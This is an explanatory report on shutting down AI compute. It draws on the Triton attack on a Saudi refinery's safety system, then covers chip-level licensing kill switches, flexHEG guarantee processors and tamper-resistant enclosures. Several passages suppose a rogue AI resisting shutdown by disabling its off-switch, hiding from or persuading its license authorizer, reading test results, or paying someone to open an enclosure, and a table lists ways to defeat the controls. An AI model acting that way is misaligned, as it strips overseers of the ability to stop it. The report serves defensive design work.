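With a beta factor of 6%, the chance of a shared failure is 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006. Separate failures add about 0.00026, for a total of 0.00086, or about 1 in 1,160. With a beta factor of 15%, the total is about 0.0017, or 1 in 580, and the sensors no longer reach level 3. Adding more sensors of the same type would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures.

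For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They suggested raising the beta factor for pressure, temperature, level and flow sensors from the 6% in an industry handbook to 15%, and for other equipment from 5–7% to 11–20%. They concluded that earlier predictions of reliability may have been too optimistic. The number of shared failures varied widely between installations, so an average is a rough guide to any one of them.

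The hypothetical fleet of 12,500 management controllers had the same problem. Maintenance records can show how often accidental shared faults occur, but they reveal little about deliberate attacks. *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a paper by the engineering contractor Capula, cites Triton as proof that attackers can target safety systems. Capula considers it indefensible to assume, as much of classical safety analysis does, that a digitally connected plant's ordinary controls and safety system won't fail together.

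### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

US prosecutors did not name the refinery. Hart Energy reported that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a large refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. They may have been there much longer. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that they had been in that network for at least a year before they reached the safety system.

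According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the attackers next moved from a server that stored records of the plant's operation to an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. These controllers, Triconex models made by Schneider Electric, protected the burners and sulfur recovery equipment, where a malfunction could cause an explosion or release toxic gas.

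On June 2 one controller shut down and halted the refinery. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after about a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, six controllers began a safety shutdown. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the company looked further. Investigators from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of Petro Rabigh, found Triton along with a lot of other malware.

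The second stoppage lasted ten days and cost an estimated $938,000 in revenue, according to Idaho National Laboratory. That estimate seems low. E&E News reported that the company's annual sales were more than $9 billion, or about $1 million an hour, but also that only part of the complex had stopped.

The intruders probably did not want either shutdown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarizes the indictment, which alleges that they designed Triton to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. They could then have damaged the refinery and injured people nearby. Instead, Triton caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down. E&E News' sources also thought the intruders had meant to stay hidden and wait.

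Prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute belonging to Russia's defense ministry. No court has tested the charges. The US government had already publicly blamed the institute, and the Treasury sanctioned it in October 2020, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported. Prosecutors also allege that the group tried and failed to break into a US company with similar refineries in 2018.

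### The network and the key

The refinery used a respected make of safety system but neglected two basic precautions. A badly configured firewall let the intruders into the office network, and the refinery had not properly separated the safety controllers from its other networks.

Companies may connect the two systems because, as Dragos notes, sharing a network saves wiring and lets operators see the safety sensors on their usual screens. A stricter design lets data out of the safety system but no commands in, so an engineer has to walk to a particular workstation to reprogram the safety system. Data center operators face the same choice when they decide how much of the management network to share with other traffic.

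The other precaution was a physical key switch on each controller, which can't be turned over a network. Its "run" setting blocks changes to the safety program, and its "program" setting allows them. Staff had left some controllers in program mode while the plant was operating, and the intruders could alter only those. Switching those controllers to run mode would have stopped the intruders, at least with the software they had.

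Schneider Electric's instructions already covered both points. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) repeated them in an alert that December: keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, never leave them in program mode, and show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in that mode. The alarm matters because leaving the key in the program position doesn't visibly affect production. An engineer who expects to make another change next week has a reason to leave it there.

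In June 2018, Schneider Electric also released a version that fixed the flaw Triton exploited. Nearly four years later, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that plants were still using older versions. Replacing a safety controller is slow, and most plants would rather not stop production to do it.

### Disarming the system or setting it off

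An intruder who can reach a shutdown system over a network can disarm it, so that it does nothing when a real danger arises, or trigger it to stop a plant that is running normally.

Dragos considered a false shutdown more likely than physical damage in such attacks because it takes much less knowledge to cause. An intruder need only trigger a noticeable fault, and the plant may stay shut while engineers work out whether they can trust the safety system. To cause physical damage, an intruder has to know which safeguard to remove and what the process will do without it. The plant may also have other protection. According to a US government analysis quoted in the Canadian alert, weakening the safety system does not disrupt a plant that is running normally, so the attacker also has to disturb the process.

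The need to coordinate two attacks is less reassuring with AI, because a rogue workload that disabled its own off-switch would already be the dangerous process.

The design that makes false shutdowns easy also exposed the intrusion. Triconex controllers contain three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the August shutdown began when a check comparing the program code on the three processors failed. The FBI attributes the failure to bugs in Triton. If the system had been designed to keep running through such faults, the intruders might have gone undiscovered until they were ready to act.

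Luck played a large part in this, and better-written software might have passed the check. Still, the design left the intruders very little room for error, which helps against attackers who can't rehearse on an exact copy of the plant.

The first shutdown should have exposed the attackers, but the specialists were looking for a broken part and were satisfied when the controller seemed to work. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider an attack whenever a safety system fails, and having outside investigators ready to call. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 signs of the intrusion that preceded the August shutdown, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them.

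Operators of AI clusters could easily repeat the mistake. Hardware faults are routine in a cluster with thousands of GPUs. If tampering with a management controller caused a server to stop, software such as NVIDIA's Mission Control might log it as another hardware failure and carry on. Investigating every fault would be impractical, but unexplained faults in the shutdown equipment itself should be rare enough to investigate.

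When the company changed its passwords and added a second login step, the intruders found a way around it. Later they broke into a file server to read how the refinery had responded to the shutdown. An operator who tests an AI off-switch should therefore be careful about where it stores the test results, since a capable agent could look for them too.

Jeffries and colleagues also recommend safeguards that don't rely on programmable controllers. Examples are pressure relief valves, simple relay circuits and staff who can stop the plant by hand. In a data center, the nearest equivalents are the emergency power-off button and the rack disconnect.

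### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A refinery's safety system works automatically because engineers can specify in advance what counts as dangerous. For example, they calculate the pressure a vessel can bear and set the limit some way below it. AI developers have no equivalent measurement, so it is easier for them to copy the refinery's means of shutting down than its means of detecting danger. A cluster running a rogue workload may draw the same power and produce the same heat as one doing useful work, and monitoring programs miss a good deal of bad behavior.

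The engineers also know which valve to close. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would have to find out during an AI incident, including its source, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. A refinery's designers answer all of these questions before the plant opens.

A more fundamental difference is that an AI system might try to avoid being stopped, while a chemical process does not exploit an untested sensor or change its behavior when engineers add another. Engineers can estimate a probability of failure on demand for a refinery's safety system because faults arise by accident, at rates they can infer from past records. Against an AI system that resisted shutdown, the probability would depend on how capable the system was and what it could reach, and both could change with the next model. The people who wrote Triton had already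 made the refinery's own figures unreliable in this way. An operator can still measure how often an off-switch works when nothing opposes it, but should not present the result as a safety integrity level for stopping a rogue AI.

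## A lock inside the chip: Petrie's embedded off-switch

A chip with a built-in dead-man's switch would stop computing unless it kept receiving permission, like the refinery valve that closes when its signal disappears. The most detailed published design comes from James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small locks across every AI chip, so that someone who defeated a few of them would gain nothing.

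### The 2024 proposals

The idea grew out of export controls. The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. When it updated the rules a year later, it also asked for technical ideas that could support them. In January 2024, two American research organizations published similar answers. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module on every data center AI chip. The module would keep the chip from running unless it had approved firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license, renewed periodically by the manufacturer or a regulator.

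RAND called its version "offline licensing" because the chip checks its license without contacting anyone. A chip whose license had run out would fall to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 such mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licenses to temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computing.

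A month later, a University of Cambridge-led group suggested a co-processor holding a certificate that a regulator could renew or revoke, as HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reported. The group called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

CNAS was more optimistic because companies already use many of the parts. iPhones refuse to install unauthorized apps, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centers haven't been compromised. But engineers rarely design commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to close this gap.

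CNAS was immediately concerned with smuggled chips, but it also had broader uses in mind. Tim Fist, one of its authors, says in Knight's *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024) that a developer might have to pass a safety evaluation before deploying a model. Critics objected at once, including the Center for Data Innovation in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024).

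### Offline licensing through firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) presents the simplest version, which chipmakers could send to existing chips as a firmware update. Each license is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The regulator signs it with a private key that only the regulator has. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

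When the chip starts, it checks for a license it has not used, records the serial number and counts down the cycles the license allows. At zero it halts and checks for another. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

Petrie thought a company could build a rough version in three months and deploy a finished one within a year. NVIDIA's public documents suggested that its H100 chip already had the necessary security features.

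Petrie acknowledges several weaknesses in the design. Someone with physical access might tamper with the usage meter or the memory that records old licenses, although doing this reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult and expensive. If the manufacturer signed a faulty firmware release, owners could keep using the fault to escape licensing on any chip not yet updated past that version. Owners could also save up licenses and keep running their chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. By 2025, Petrie's main criticism was that firmware licensing has single points of failure, so a sophisticated attacker needs to defeat only one of them.

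### How a security block works

The 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of "security blocks", small circuits that each control some simple but essential part of the chip's work. One block might add numbers, while another directs data to the left or right. Every block goes through the same steps independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it refuses to do its part of the work.
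2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip sends the nonce to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that particular nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
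5. Each operation that the block carries out uses up one unit of the allowance.
6. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work until another license arrives.

The nonce deals with two weaknesses of the firmware version. An old license is useless because it does not match the new nonce, and an owner cannot collect licenses for nonces that do not exist yet. The owner can build up a reserve of licenses only if the authorizer agrees to sign them.

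If even a small part of a chip stops working, the whole computation is likely to produce wrong results. An unauthorized user would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In computer security, an attacker usually needs to succeed only once, while the defender must succeed every time. Petrie argues that this design reverses those requirements.

It also creates a reliability risk for legitimate owners. The refinery's safety system needed signals from two of its three sensors to stop the plant, but on Petrie's chip one failed block could effectively disable the chip. With 10,000 blocks per chip, each block's chance of failure would have to be about one in a million or less for 99% of chips to have no failed blocks. Petrie expects chipmakers to manage this risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip. That seems reasonable for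 random defects, since chips already contain billions of working transistors, but a design error common to all the blocks could stop every chip of that model.

### Why there is no "off" signal

Petrie chose a dead-man's switch because an "off" signal may never reach a stolen chip. The chip could be in an unknown place, and a thief can easily shield it from radio signals and disconnect it from the internet. With a dead-man's switch, the chip needs permission to keep running, so isolating it only makes it stop sooner.

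Likewise, a rogue workload that cut its chips off from their operator would eventually run out of licenses.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, takes the opposite approach. A circuit on the chip disables or slows the chip when it receives an authenticated signal from a trusted external monitor. Forzani tested this in the circuit designs of two small GPUs. The circuit can act much faster than an expiring license, but only if the signal gets through.

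### Checking the numbers

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

So the blocks would use very little silicon. But a transistor count doesn't include the work of fitting them among tightly packed circuits, which Petrie accepts could complicate the chip's layout.

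Another of the paper's calculations contains a slip. To show that nonces will not repeat, Petrie estimates how many licenses authorizers would issue over five years, assuming 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses per block per day. The printed answer is 36 trillion, but those factors give a tenth of that:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 trillion

The printed total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses elsewhere, so the mistake is probably in the number of blocks. The conclusion holds either way. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches an earlier license is about 1 in 10²⁵ with 36 trillion licenses and 1 in 10²⁶ with 3.65 trillion. The chance that any two of 36 trillion nonces match is higher, but still only about 1 in 500 billion. These odds hold only if the nonces are truly random, which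 is hard to verify, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a counter instead.

The number of blocks matters more for communication. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would need 16 kilobytes and 10,000 would need 160. Petrie notes that even the smaller amount may worry operators of data centers that deliberately have no outside connection, because outgoing data could carry secrets.

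The authorizer would also have a heavy workload. For the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs used earlier, with 10,000 blocks per chip, each renewal would require a billion signatures. Two renewals a day would require about 23,000 signatures a second. Machines would have to do the signing, though a person could approve the whole cluster in one decision.

### Attacks and countermeasures

Petrie's main aim is to stop anyone from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. The main adversary is a secret project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise but no state behind it. A more ambitious aim is to resist a government that has the chips, openly tries to unlock them, and may have helped design or manufacture them. The blocks must also not give attackers a way to stop legitimate owners' chips, leak their data or alter their results.

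| Type of attack | Possible result | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a license | Unlimited use of the chip | A new nonce for every license |
| Avoiding the blocks | Computing on paths that no block controls | An audit of the chip's layout, with several blocks on every path |
| Causing electrical faults | A block skips its check | Thousands of separate blocks, random timing and fault detectors |
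| Altering the circuits | A block no longer needs a license | Very small features, with the security circuits right next to the essential ones |
| Extracting secrets | Forged licenses | No secrets on the chip, only public keys |
| Tampering during design or manufacture | A hidden way to bypass or misuse the blocks | Audits, and taking apart a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the cryptography | Forged licenses | Several kinds of cryptography, and some blocks that use none |

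The design relies on its large number of blocks to protect against physical attacks, since altering one circuit is hard and altering thousands on each chip is much harder. As with the refinery's sensors, having many blocks helps far less against a flaw they all share.

Petrie proposes varying the design of the blocks. Some would use signature methods that should resist quantum computers, and others would use secret keys instead of public ones. A third kind would use no cryptography. It would share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each license would reveal 50 of them to prove it is genuine. After about 100 licenses, enough for five years of monthly renewals, up to half the secret would be public. An attacker would then need roughly 2²⁵ guesses to fake a license, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

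This helps protect against theft, because every kind of block would have to fail before a thief could use the chip freely. It also gives the chip more ways to stop by mistake, since a fault in any one kind could disable it.

Ansari points out a different weakness: the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. A tamper-resistant enclosure would make the controls easier to protect but would bring back a single point of failure.

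### Who holds the keys

An attacker who stole the authorizer's private key could sign unlimited licenses without tampering with any block. Petrie suggests storing the key in hardware security modules, which are guarded devices that sign messages without revealing the key, and requiring several independent parties to sign each license. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft.

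That last precaution is hard to reconcile with Petrie's plan to make the public key a permanent part of the circuit, so that nobody can change it by accident or on purpose. After a theft, nobody could replace the key in chips already sold. Chips made from the same master pattern would also share a key, so giving each batch its own would mean changing part of that pattern.

If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would use up their allowances and never work again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several locations. Each backup makes permanent loss less likely but must also be guarded.

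The number of signatures required affects both risks. Suppose three regulators hold keys and every license needs all three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys, but any one regulator could stop every chip by refusing to sign, and so could anyone who cut that regulator off. If two signatures were enough, a thief would need only two keys, and one refusal would no longer stop the chips. Requiring unanimity therefore makes it easier to halt a dangerous system but harder to keep hospitals and businesses running.

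In 2024 Petrie argued that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets licenses, because refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity, but that they could still deliver licenses a regulator had approved. The 2025 paper leaves open who the authorizer would be and mentions domestic regulators and groups of countries as possibilities.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a more participatory scheme for AI agents already in use. People affected by an agent would periodically spend a special currency to support or oppose its operation, and the result would set how much computing its next license allows. To keep rich participants from dominating, the scheme adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who spend 4 units each count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 counts for only 36. A separate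 safety limit caps the computing, however popular the agent is.

This would be a poor way to handle a rogue AI, and Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme. They also think the main unsolved problem is that the agent could manipulate the voters.

### Surviving an outage delays a shutdown

If chips lose contact with the authorizer, they stop when their allowances run out. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to give people time to restore the connection or find another. In an emergency, staff could use satellite links or carry the licenses to the site on a storage device.

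Tolerating outages makes shutdown slower. To keep running through a two-day outage that might begin at any moment, a chip must always have at least two days of allowance left. The chip will therefore run for at least two more days after the authorizer stops signing, because the authorizer cannot cancel an allowance that a block has already received.

Suppose each license lasts 12 hours and the owner always renews when two days of licensed time remain. The chips would have kept running through both the Facebook and the Rogers outages, but they would also run for another 48 to 60 hours after a decision to stop them. No license length avoids this tradeoff, because the chip cannot distinguish an authorizer that refuses to sign from one that is unreachable.

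The delay could be longer than the license suggests, because the blocks count operations, not hours. A two-day allowance would last 20 days on a chip working at a tenth of its usual rate. The firmware version counts clock cycles, which Petrie chose partly because they track time more closely.

An owner who can still cut the power can stop the chip at once, without waiting for its allowance to run out. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip cannot start work again without new licenses. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of management controllers, which is that anyone with the right login can turn the servers back on.

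It would also make accidents harder to recover from. After a power failure, no chip in the building could work until the licensing connection was running, even if the chips had days of allowance left when the power failed.

### A rogue workload on licensed chips

Petrie's 2025 paper considers loss of control. In one example, a leading laboratory discovers that a common way of building AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. Governments might then want to halt large numbers of chips, including some in places they cannot inspect, and a delay of a few days could be acceptable.

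A rogue workload in its owner's data center is a different problem, because the chips there have valid licenses. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) criticize hardware proposals in general for guarding against people who should not have the chips, when a frontier model may be an insider using chips it has permission to use.

The criticism is fair because the blocks cannot tell a rogue workload from an ordinary one. Someone has to notice the problem and refuse the next license. If renewal is automatic, the rogue workload will keep getting licenses until someone does. It might also hide what it is doing from the authorizer or try to persuade the authorizer to renew.

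Still, the blocks have an advantage over management controllers, which software in full control of a server may be able to disable. Controlling the server does not let a workload forge a signature, and Petrie's design treats everything outside the block as untrusted. If the authorizer is independent and willing to refuse authorization, the design would make a good slow backstop behind faster controls. One of those might be NVIDIA's Sentry, which can isolate misbehaving agents within milliseconds, according to *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026).

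Ma and Forzani propose slowing a suspicious AI system rather than stopping it. On a simulated NVIDIA A100, an older data center GPU, they restricted parts of the memory system while the chip ran typical language model calculations. Shrinking the L2 cache, a shared memory store, mainly slowed the stage in which a model processes its input, while adding a delay to it slowed the stage in which the model generates its answer. At their strongest, these restrictions cut performance by about 80%, and performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, far less than a thousandth of a second. Six ordinary programs generally slowed much less, though one restriction also slowed one of them severely.

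At a fifth of normal speed, a day's work takes five days. That would give investigators time to check whether an alarm is real, and slowing the chips for a false alarm would disrupt much less work than shutting them down. But a dangerous system would still be running, and the method, unlike a dead-man's switch, depends on a trigger reaching the chip. Ma and Forzani require a trigger that nobody can forge, but they acknowledge that an AI or a hostile person might try to block it.

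Petrie suggests, only as an idea for later research, that future licenses could cover a particular model or an approved workload. An authorizer could then withdraw permission from one system without affecting the others, which would suit an owner's cluster much better.

### How far it is from being built

In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Barnett and colleagues had reached much the same view a year earlier. About a week after Ansari's review, the Future of Life Institute announced in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that it had prototyped ways to shut down AI through hardware. The announcement gave no technical details, so it is hard to know how closely this work resembles Petrie's design.

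Petrie's profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists building off-switches for AI accelerators among Petrie's current projects, and Ma and Forzani cite a "Security Block Architecture" that Petrie and Peter Drotos put online in 2026. There is no sign of a public test on a manufactured AI chip. The claim that thousands of blocks can resist a billion-dollar attack rests on reasoning alone until someone builds such a chip and lets skilled attackers try to break it.

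Building this off-switch at scale would need the help of a leading chip designer, and NVIDIA publicly opposes kill switches in chips. Even with NVIDIA's support, the process would be slow. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. A project that started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI tools might speed up the design work, but companies would still have to manufacture and install the chips.

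Those four years look about right when measured by the share of computing power that would have locks. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, unlocked chips would supply half of the total after ten months and about 4% after four years. But unless their owners retired them, the old chips could still run any model they can run today, and no authorizer could stop them by withholding a license.

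## Tamper-resistant control modules: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Chipmakers would have to design Petrie's security blocks into a chip from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG that puts the controls beside the chip, so that engineers might be able to add them to existing hardware. A small computer, the "guarantee processor", observes what an AI chip is doing and can enforce rules about it. A secure enclosure around both protects them from tampering.

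The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple, who imagined chips that would automatically enforce internationally agreed rules without reporting to anyone. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), included sensors that would disable a chip if someone tampered with it. By April 2025, Dalrymple and three co-authors had concluded that parts of this vision were probably infeasible, because many safety rules are too vague for a chip to check and nobody could justify complete trust in hardware that had never been widely used. Their revised version lets owners use the processor only to prove how they have used their chips, and makes enforcement optional, although an off-switch would require it.

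### How an interlock could halt a job

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose putting a component called an interlock on the accelerator's main data path. All data and instructions bound for the accelerator would pass through the interlock, so the guarantee processor could read them and stop a job by blocking further traffic.

For jobs that use many chips, the guarantee processors would also control which chips can exchange data:

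1. The operator declares which accelerators need to communicate.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission. If the authority agrees, it sends a signed approval and the public keys of the approved partners.
3. Each guarantee processor creates a temporary key for its outgoing data and sends it, encrypted, to those partners.
4. The partners use the temporary key to read the data. To any other chip, the data is meaningless.

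Without approval, a training run that needs thousands of chips could not start. (Petrie and Aarne also describe a version that looks up the keys locally and asks nobody's permission.)

The interlocks could also halt a running job, for example when it reaches a limit on the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each interlock would keep a log of the operations done by every chip whose results had reached it, and attach the log to all outgoing data. The log has a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only running totals, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

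Petrie's security blocks cannot enforce a rule like this because they have no information about the job. A guarantee processor could stop one job and let others continue.

But the hardware can evaluate a job only by its calculations. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, it cannot determine whether a user searching for security flaws means to repair or exploit them. It might also fail to detect a rogue workload, so people would still have to order a stop.

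An uncooperative owner could block the order, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable remote off-switch here too. They also suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the processor received regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months. Three months is far too long in an emergency, so authorities would have to choose a shorter interval in advance.

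Petrie and colleagues also discuss letting some basic computing, such as work on small clusters, continue whatever the authorities decide. This would protect owners from a regulator that abused its power. It would also weaken the off-switch, because copies of a rogue AI running on single servers might qualify for the exemption.

### Where the guarantee processor could go

Software is the quickest way to add such checks, but a developer could run different software. Cryptographic proofs of what a computer has done also need no new hardware, but they remain "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, in which the think tank IFP argues for much the same design as flexHEG. New firmware for existing components would be harder to evade than software, but the components' manufacturers would have to sign it.

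Building the processor into the AI chip would give the best security and take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. To save time, Petrie and Aarne looked for components that engineers could reprogram or replace.

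| Location | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small processors already on the AI chip | They have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with | Their designs are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot easily check them |
| The chip's high-bandwidth memory | It holds the model while it runs | Current memory has little or no processing ability |
| The network card | It handles the traffic between servers, and other companies can make it | Data centers would have to change their own network and encryption systems |
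| The server's control module (DC-SCM) | Operators can replace it easily | It is off the main data path |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising choice for a project without a chipmaker's help. Amazon already uses its own cards to isolate customers from one another.

An interlock closer to the chip would see more but have to work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with nearby GPUs, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne assume that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. For the network connection, that comes to this share of the H100's computing capacity:

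(128 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5%

Encrypting the traffic between nearby GPUs would take about 3%, and encrypting the memory traffic about 11%.

The network card has less work to do partly because much of the traffic between GPUs bypasses it. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack, for example, exchange data over separate links, so the card would have to read the GPUs' memory to check that activity.

### The replaceable control module

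The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard plug-in card that serves as a management controller. GB200 trays use a version about 10% smaller than the standard, with the same electrical connections. An operator could replace the module with a flexHEG version without changing the server's main board. The module already receives the board's power readings, and engineers might be able to let it read the accelerators' memory too. The accelerators' speed depends less on the module than on the network card, so changing the module would probably cause less disruption than changing the card.

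Petrie and Aarne are cautious about the module because data can reach the accelerator without passing through it. The module would have to rely on reports from other components, or on what it could read from memory through a chain of them. An attacker who controlled one of those components might send the module false readings while the accelerator did something else. An interlock is harder to bypass with false readings because it handles the data the accelerator actually uses.

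False readings would defeat an automatic rule, such as a limit on training. They matter less when a person orders the power off, because a management controller can carry out that order without information about the workload. For this purpose, a flexHEG module would mainly be a controller with better protection than those in the runZero survey. But false readings could still mislead anyone who relied on the module to confirm that the server had stopped.

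### Tamper evidence and tamper response

Anyone with physical access to a server could try to remove its controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes tamper-evident measures, which let an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered, from tamper-respondent measures, which act when they detect interference, for example by deleting keys.

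Tamper evidence is enough for checking how owners have used their chips, provided that inspectors can visit. Enforcing a rule against an owner who breaks it openly requires hardware that disables the chip before the owner can remove the controls.

Seals, locks and cameras provide the simplest evidence of tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining cameras and access logs with cryptographic proof of what a data center is running. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could defeat seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators without being noticed.

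An enclosure needs sensors to respond to tampering. A fine conductive mesh in its walls changes its electrical properties if someone cuts it. Another method sends radio waves around the inside and looks for changes in how they reflect. On detecting a breach, the device could erase the key that the GPU needs to start, as some commercial security modules already do with their own keys. It could also blow fuses inside the chip or physically destroy the chip.

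Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. It therefore cannot serve as a remote off-switch, but the separation also prevents an intruder who takes over the guarantee processors from using it to destroy a fleet of chips.

Tamper sensors need electricity, so the protection could lapse when a server is unplugged or in transit. The 2025 paper on hardware-enabled mechanisms suggests adding backup batteries or keeping the chips powered throughout shipping, as is done with refrigerated cargo.

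An enclosure can also protect a chip while the power is off if its physical structure supplies a key that unlocks data the chip needs. Tiny manufacturing differences make each enclosure unique, and the device measures them at startup to calculate the key. Cutting the enclosure while the power is off would change the measurements, so the device could not recover the key. The circuits that take these measurements also check for tampering while the device is running.

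Petrie and Aarne point out that this calculation might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so an enclosure may need both. Another weakness is that if the locked data is firmware common to every chip, a single leaked copy could let attackers restart all the chips they have tampered with.

Enclosures protect mainly against people. A rogue workload cannot open one itself, though it might persuade or pay someone to do so.

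### False alarms, repairs and heat

A false alarm could destroy working hardware, so even a very low rate would matter in a cluster with thousands of chips. If each of the 12,500 servers in the earlier example had its own enclosure, and each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years on average, the cluster would have 125 a year, or about one every three days. If each alarm destroyed all eight GPUs in the server, the operator would lose 1,000 GPUs a year, or 1% of the total. Erasing a key instead would be cheaper if the manufacturer could safely restore it, but an attacker might then try to obtain or imitate the restoration process.

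Repairs are a problem because the enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 54 interruptions a day. Many would not require anyone to open a server, but a few a day that did would make permanently sealed enclosures expensive.

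One answer is to seal spare accelerators inside a larger enclosure and keep using the enclosure after a few have failed. A rack-sized enclosure would also be easier to fit, because it doesn't have to match the shape of each chip. But an attacker who got into it would get access to dozens of GPUs at once.

The chips also have to stay cool, and some NVIDIA chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each. If the enclosure wall lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving an opening for tools. Most earlier research concerned low-power devices such as smart cards, which don't have this problem.

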